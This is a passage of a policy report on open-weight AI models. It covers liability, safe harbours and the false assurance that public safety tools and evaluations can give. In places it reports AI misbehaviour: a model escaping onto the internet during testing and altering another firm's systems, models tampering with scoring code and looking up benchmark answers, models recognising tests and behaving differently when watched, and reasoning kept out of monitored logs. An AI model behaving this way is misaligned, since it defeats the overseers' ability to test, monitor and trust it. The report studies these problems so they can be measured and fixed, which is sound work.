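An open-weight developer can follow the publishing rules as easily as a closed one, but it will have less to report because it learns about incidents with downloaded copies only if someone tells it. These laws also don't compensate injured customers, who would have to rely on ordinary state law.

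The voluntary federal testing framework leaves out open-weight models. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that they should get the same tests as closed models, using Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the model's successor, Muse Spark 1.2. The article reasonably argues that publishing the weights is no reason to test the new model less.

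### Duties under the November 2026 framework

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, proposes a fuller division of duties. It was written by Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, and Z.ai, the maker of the GLM models. The framework is voluntary and covers only open-weight models near the frontier, so the 8-billion-parameter model would be outside its scope.

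Most of the work falls on the developer before release. It should test what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model by fine-tuning it, then put the model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after someone modifies the model | Full weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable with extra measures | In stages, or only to vetted users |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspended until the developer has reassessed the model |

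The framework gives Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first. Z.ai then opened wider access through its servers, and published the weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

After release, the companies that adapt, host and deploy the model each need their own way to manage risk. Hosting sites and deployers can check who their users are and watch for misuse. The Irish firm both adapts and deploys the model, so it would have two sets of duties. With eight staff, it might make one person responsible for recording the version of each component, retesting the app after every change and dealing with complaints.

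The framework explicitly leaves open who is responsible when someone modifies an open-weight model to cause harm. Z.ai has an interest in the answer because a clear rule might make it liable for modified copies of GLM. Still, the framework calls for frontier developers to do more before release than either American state law does, particularly in testing fine-tuned copies.

### Whether public tools shift responsibility

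A public tool doesn't move much legal responsibility away from the seller, and could even raise the standard the seller has to meet. In a negligence case, the court asks whether the seller took reasonable care. That would be harder to show if the seller used no filter when a suitable one was available for free.

Reasonable care isn't a defence under the new directive. A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. But it will struggle to argue that a guard model's weak points were undiscoverable if the public body that supplied the model has published them. The due-diligence evidence that Japanese companies want from J-AISI's tool would therefore be more useful in a European negligence case than in a product liability case.

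Responsibility could still shift in practice, because a developer may do less safety work if it expects governments and small firms to do it later. The developer would save money, taxpayers would fund the tools, and the small firm would bear the losses when the tools fail. Nobody appears to have shown that a public tool has had this effect on a developer. The effect is unlikely so far because most of the tools have few known users, but it could become a problem if they are widely adopted.

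The case for protecting public suppliers from liability is that they might otherwise stop publishing safety tools. Suppose 500 products use a free guard model, and each has a 1% chance per year of leading to a €200,000 claim. If the supplier had to pay these claims, it would expect to lose €1 million a year on a tool that brings in no income. It would probably withdraw the tool, leaving many small firms without a filter.

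But making the seller pay works only if the seller has the money. With 10,000 subscribers, the Irish firm takes in €600,000 a year. If it owed the customer €800,000 in compensation for the injuries and had no insurance, the customer would probably never get the full amount. Compulsory insurance would help, and insurers would have a reason to ask for test results before setting a price.

Public bodies could accept some duties without accepting liability for damages. They could publish error rates for each version, warn known users about serious faults, and say in advance when they will stop updating a tool. That would cost much less than paying claims and would give firms the information they need to decide whether the tool is good enough for their apps.

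### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects companies from liability or penalties if they meet certain conditions. A government could, for example, protect any company that uses an approved public guard model. An injured customer would then lose their claim against the company, so responsibility for the loss would shift to the customer unless the government paid.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October 2026, is the best-known recent proposal for open-weight models. It would protect AI companies from antitrust law, which limits cooperation between competitors, so that they could work together on security threats and on stopping others from stealing or distilling their models. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.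 The protection would cover cooperation between the companies, so it wouldn't shield them from claims by people a model has harmed.

Its supporters think it would address two problems. Company lawyers are reluctant to let researchers contact rivals about security because the law is unclear, according to Just Security. And American companies release open-weight models irregularly, so developers who need to plan ahead often choose Chinese models.

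The main danger is that a promised schedule puts pressure on evaluators to pass a model. If a company would lose its antitrust protection for missing a date because its model failed, both the company and the government would have a reason to want a pass. The evaluator would need to be able to delay a release without triggering a penalty.

Another American proposal would require CAISI to test frontier models before release. In its comments on the proposal, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) shows how a weak evaluation rule can fail. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute sees liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the other duties.

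That is also a good argument against protecting companies from injury claims just for installing a public guard model. Protected companies would have less reason to check whether the model worked in their product or to replace it when it became outdated. A government that wanted to reward companies for using public tools could reduce regulatory fines for those that also tested the whole product and kept it up to date, without limiting injured customers' claims.

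## Whether public tools give false assurance

The Irish firm whose app put a customer in hospital had installed two public safeguards, and both failed. If installing them had also persuaded the firm to skip its own tests, they would have given it false assurance and done harm as well as good.

People get false assurance when a system looks safer than it is and they don't notice the gap. Researchers have measured several such gaps, but they know much less about what the tools' users believe.

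| Source of the gap | Example | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A test covers less than readers assume | The assessment of Kimi K3 covered only hacking | Narrow tests are common, and some announcements have overstated results |
| A model behaves differently when it recognises a test | The refusal rate a bank measures with Inspect may not match what its customers see | Researchers have measured this, with errors in both directions |
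| A modified copy lacks the original's safeguard | A fine-tuned copy of SEA-LION SECURE may no longer refuse | Strong |
| People read a government name as approval | A supplier advertises that it tested its chatbot with a British government tool | Mostly conjecture |

### Tests that cover less than they seem to

The Kimi K3 assessment concerns hacking, as its title makes clear, but a hurried reader could take "tested by two governments" to cover the whole model, including how it treats a suicidal customer. GovTech left similar gaps. It tested SECURE on abuse but not on requests for help with crime, and it gave no LionGuard 2 score for the more severe level of self-harm. Young also found that a guard model's score on public prompts may not carry over to new ones.

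A test can also fail to measure what its name suggests. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that models cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. NIST describes similar findings from METR, which saw models tampering with scoring code, and Scale AI, which caught models looking up benchmark answers online. Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is, so in a test for dangerous abilities it is more likely to cause a false alarm than false assurance.

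The UK AI Security Institute found that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power. A test with a low computing limit could therefore make a dangerous model look harmless.

The University of Oxford's announcement of *Deep Ignorance* and the abstract of the SECURE paper both claimed more than the results supported. If researchers and their press offices can overstate a result, a busy compliance manager can too. But neither case shows that anyone deployed a less safe product because of the overstatement.

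### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to tell that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". Suppose the bank's model recognises a share $r$ of the test requests as a test. It refuses a share $a$ of those requests and a share $b$ of the rest. If it never mistakes a customer for a tester, its refusal rate in service is $b$, and the error in the test is

$$ra + (1-r)b - b = r(a-b)$$

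If the model recognises 40% of the bank's test requests as tests, and refuses 95% of those but only 70% of the others, the bank measures a refusal rate of 80%, while the rate for its customers' requests is 70%. If the model refused less often when it recognised a test, the measured rate would be too low and the model would look less safe than it is.

Evaluation awareness has become more common. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the website of the research group FAR.AI, reports that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. It has also risen in open-weight models. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, attributes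 the finding to a laboratory called Neo Research and names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among the models.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concludes that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could go undetected.

Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does, and when it does, the change isn't always for the better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), an OpenAI study, looked at agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable real use. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated what the test was for.

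Hsu and Arnesen then told the agents that they were in a test, which alone made no significant difference. Also stating a purpose for the test shifted the success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A company relying on these tests would have thought the models less safe than they were.

More worryingly, a model may behave better when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a small experiment that tempted Anthropic's models to take an improper shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it "very tentative".

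The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. The added line told Fable that the test was a benchmark and also what it measured, and Hsu and Arnesen found that the stated purpose is what matters. This is only one possible explanation, since the models also differ. In any case, the size and direction of the error vary, so a tester can't correct a score by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

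OpenAI's latest account, *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), treats evaluation awareness as a routine measurement problem and discusses it together with external validity, meaning whether a test result holds outside the test. The company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment, and audits in which testers look for bad behaviour. A small firm with a downloaded model and a public harness usually has only the fixed tests.

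### Monitoring is falling behind

Testers often look for evaluation awareness in a model's written reasoning. The clearest case in *where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 overview, is Meta's Muse Spark, which named Apollo Research and METR as likely testers in its reasoning. But this method misses anything the model doesn't write down. The overview also reports that researchers who examined the internal workings of Anthropic's Mythos found it recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour with no trace in its reasoning.

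Such cases may become more common. On 2 December, UK AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

One test measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to ifeng's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Models tested earlier could only solve problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. UK AISI has no figures on how often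 this happens in ordinary use.

These results show that models can do more reasoning that doesn't appear in their logs, but not that they are deliberately hiding it. A log with no sign that the model suspected a test is therefore weaker evidence that it treated the scenario as real. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

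An advantage of open weights is that any skilled tester can examine the model's internal workings without the developer's permission. The Japanese and Singaporean tools for companies don't examine those workings.

### Copies without the safeguard

The evidence of false assurance is strongest for modified copies of models. TamperBench weakened the safety of every model it altered, and Casper and colleagues conclude that developers can only hope to make safeguards difficult to remove. People also remove safeguards outside laboratories, and modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

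A company can also mislead itself without bad intent. Suppose it downloads SECURE, fine-tunes it on customer service records, and tells its board that the model gives toxic replies to 8.7% of toxic prompts. GovTech measured that rate before the company fine-tuned the model, and nobody has tested whether the fine-tuned version is better or worse.

The amount of harm the missing safeguards cause is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues describe evidence on AI risks as slow to emerge and hard to assess. They say the use of AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images is well documented, but there is little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Without such data, nobody can calculate how much harm a safeguard prevents. This is even harder for open-weight models, because their developers don't see how people use them.

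### A government name

A supplier could truthfully advertise that it tested its chatbot with Inspect, "the British government's evaluation tool". A customer might not realise that the supplier chose the questions, ran the test and decided which results to publish, and that the UK AI Security Institute had no part in it.

Some companies seem to expect a government connection to influence customers and auditors. Smaller AI companies told Nolan they feared that customers would prefer models that seemed to have official approval. Some of the Japanese companies that tried J-AISI's tool wanted to know what score would satisfy their customers and auditors. Neither example shows that customers are misled.

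The more serious worry is that people who feel protected become less careful. The suppliers of these tools don't appear to have measured this, so for now it is a plausible conjecture. The damage would depend on how good the tool is. If a filter catches a share $c$ of the harmful replies that reach it, carelessness cancels the benefit only when the number of harmful replies rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

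If a filter catches 90% of harmful replies, the bank's carelessness would have to increase the number its chatbot produces before filtering tenfold to cancel the filter's benefit. If the filter catches 20%, an increase of a quarter would be enough. False assurance is therefore a much bigger danger with weak tools than with good ones. This calculation assumes that the bank would have launched the chatbot anyway. If it launched only because it had the filter, then both the harmful replies that get through and the useful answers are results of having the filter.

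A public body could study this with a fairly simple trial. It could send 200 companies the same test report, put the government's name on half of the copies, and later count how many companies in each group ran their own tests. If 60% of those that got the unnamed report did so, compared with 40% of those that got the named one, the difference would be nearly three times its standard error and unlikely to be due to chance. Reliably detecting a drop of only five percentage points would take about 3,000 companies.

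### The case for imperfect tools

UK AISI's main reply is that removable safeguards still prevent accidents. This is convincing for the bank's chatbot, but not when someone sets out to remove the safeguards.

Another reply is that outsiders can check open tools, and in several cases they have. Rosati and colleagues retested the *Deep Ignorance* models, the SEA-SafeguardBench team found a weakness in RabakBench, and users of Inspect Evals found broken tests. But checking takes time and skill, and a tool with few users will probably attract few checkers, so openness is only modest evidence that a rarely downloaded guard model works.

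Without a public tool, many small companies would have no measurement. An 82% refusal rate from a test with known flaws is better than a guess if the company treats it as rough and looks at the failures. It could be worse than a guess if the company has a rule to launch at 80% and nobody asks how the test worked. The bank can avoid this by setting the threshold well above the level it needs and having someone read a sample of replies.

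### When the supplier is also the tester

UK AISI describes part of its job as "to develop and test risk mitigations". In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it says it also wants to help establish best practice for AI companies, which could later inform formal technical standards. The institute could therefore supply a safeguard, help define good practice and then test a model that uses the safeguard, in which case reporting a poor result would mean criticising its own work.

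UK AISI's record so far is fairly reassuring. Its researchers helped show that filtering training data, a method the institute had promoted, may not last in protein models. It also disclosed that its agents had acted against real people, and paused its riskiest hacking tests until it had improved security, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes. This is good evidence of candour, but outsiders can't see results that a public body decides not to publish.

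The institute also relies on the goodwill of AI companies because it can't compel them to share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. That could make it reluctant to embarrass them. The problem is smaller for open-weight models, because the institute can download them after release like anyone else.

Blind spots shared by a filter and its test may matter more than the developers' motives. A team that doesn't know a piece of slang will leave it out of both. GovTech built both LionGuard 2 and one of its main benchmarks, and used an earlier LionGuard to judge SECURE. NII's training and test questions come from the same collection. These overlaps don't imply bad faith.

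Suppose a fifth of harmful messages use slang the team has never seen. The filter catches 95% of the other messages and 10% of these. The team's own test contains none of the slang, so it shows 95%, while the true figure is

$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 10\% = 78\%$$

A second team in the same organisation, working from the same data, would probably get 95% too.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy is to state exactly what a test covered. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI asks testers to name the claim they are testing and share the evidence that the result is valid. The claim is usually about what a model can do, how well a safeguard holds, or how models compare. By that standard, the Kimi K3 assessment supports claims about what the model can do and how it compares with others, but very few about its safeguards.

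For the bank's refusal test, the statement could list the date, the language, the version of Inspect and the number of requests. The tester should also disclose that nobody tested a modified copy. The tester can tie the result to one set of weights by publishing the file's digital fingerprint, because a fine-tuned or compressed copy would have a different one. People may still remember only the score, so the most important limit should appear in the same sentence.

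Testers should also measure the worst case they can produce, by fine-tuning the model and giving agents plenty of computing power. Since enough fine-tuning defeats any safeguard, a pass or fail result isn't very informative. Publishing the refusal rate after fine-tuning on 10, 100 and 1,000 hostile examples would be more useful, because it would show how much work an attacker needs to do. These tests cover only the attacks the testers thought of, so the real worst case may be worse.

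More realistic questions would help reduce evaluation awareness. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written prompts can be narrow or easy to recognise as tests, and propose also using public records of real conversations. The bank could use its own customers' messages in a similar way, if privacy law allows. It could then compare the model's behaviour in the test with its behaviour in service, as OpenAI has begun to do.

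Expiry dates suit some results better than others. UK AISI reports that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete by itself has been doubling every few months. If the doubling time were four months, the best models would complete tasks eight times as long after a year, and a statement about how an older model compares with them would be out of date. The weights of a released model don't change, so its score on a fixed test stays valid, although better software around the model can make it more dangerous. Guard models need the shortest expiry dates because slang and attacks keep changing. Expiry dates are useful only if someone has the money to retest.

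The most direct way to address the supplier's conflict of interest is to have someone other than the supplier do the testing, and AI companies have started to try this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes placing six people inside OpenAI for four months, with the right to publish the conditions and limits of their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out a six-week review of the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots but says they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised.

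Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside the company because tests of a finished model can't catch problems that arise earlier in development. Outsiders can download the final version of an open-weight model, so they need less help with it, but they still need the developer's help to learn what was in the training data.

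Public bodies could copy the idea at little cost by swapping tools. CAISI could test a British safeguard, and a Japanese team could test LionGuard with messages GovTech has never seen. They should use different questions and preferably different software. CAISI, METR and Apollo Research all use Inspect, so an undetected fault in it could affect the results of several seemingly independent testers.

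None of these measures stops customers from reading too much into a government's name. A public body could give suppliers a standard sentence to print beside any score, saying that the body wrote the software but didn't choose the questions, run the test or approve the product. Nobody knows whether customers would take notice, but the trial with 200 companies could include a version of the report with that sentence.
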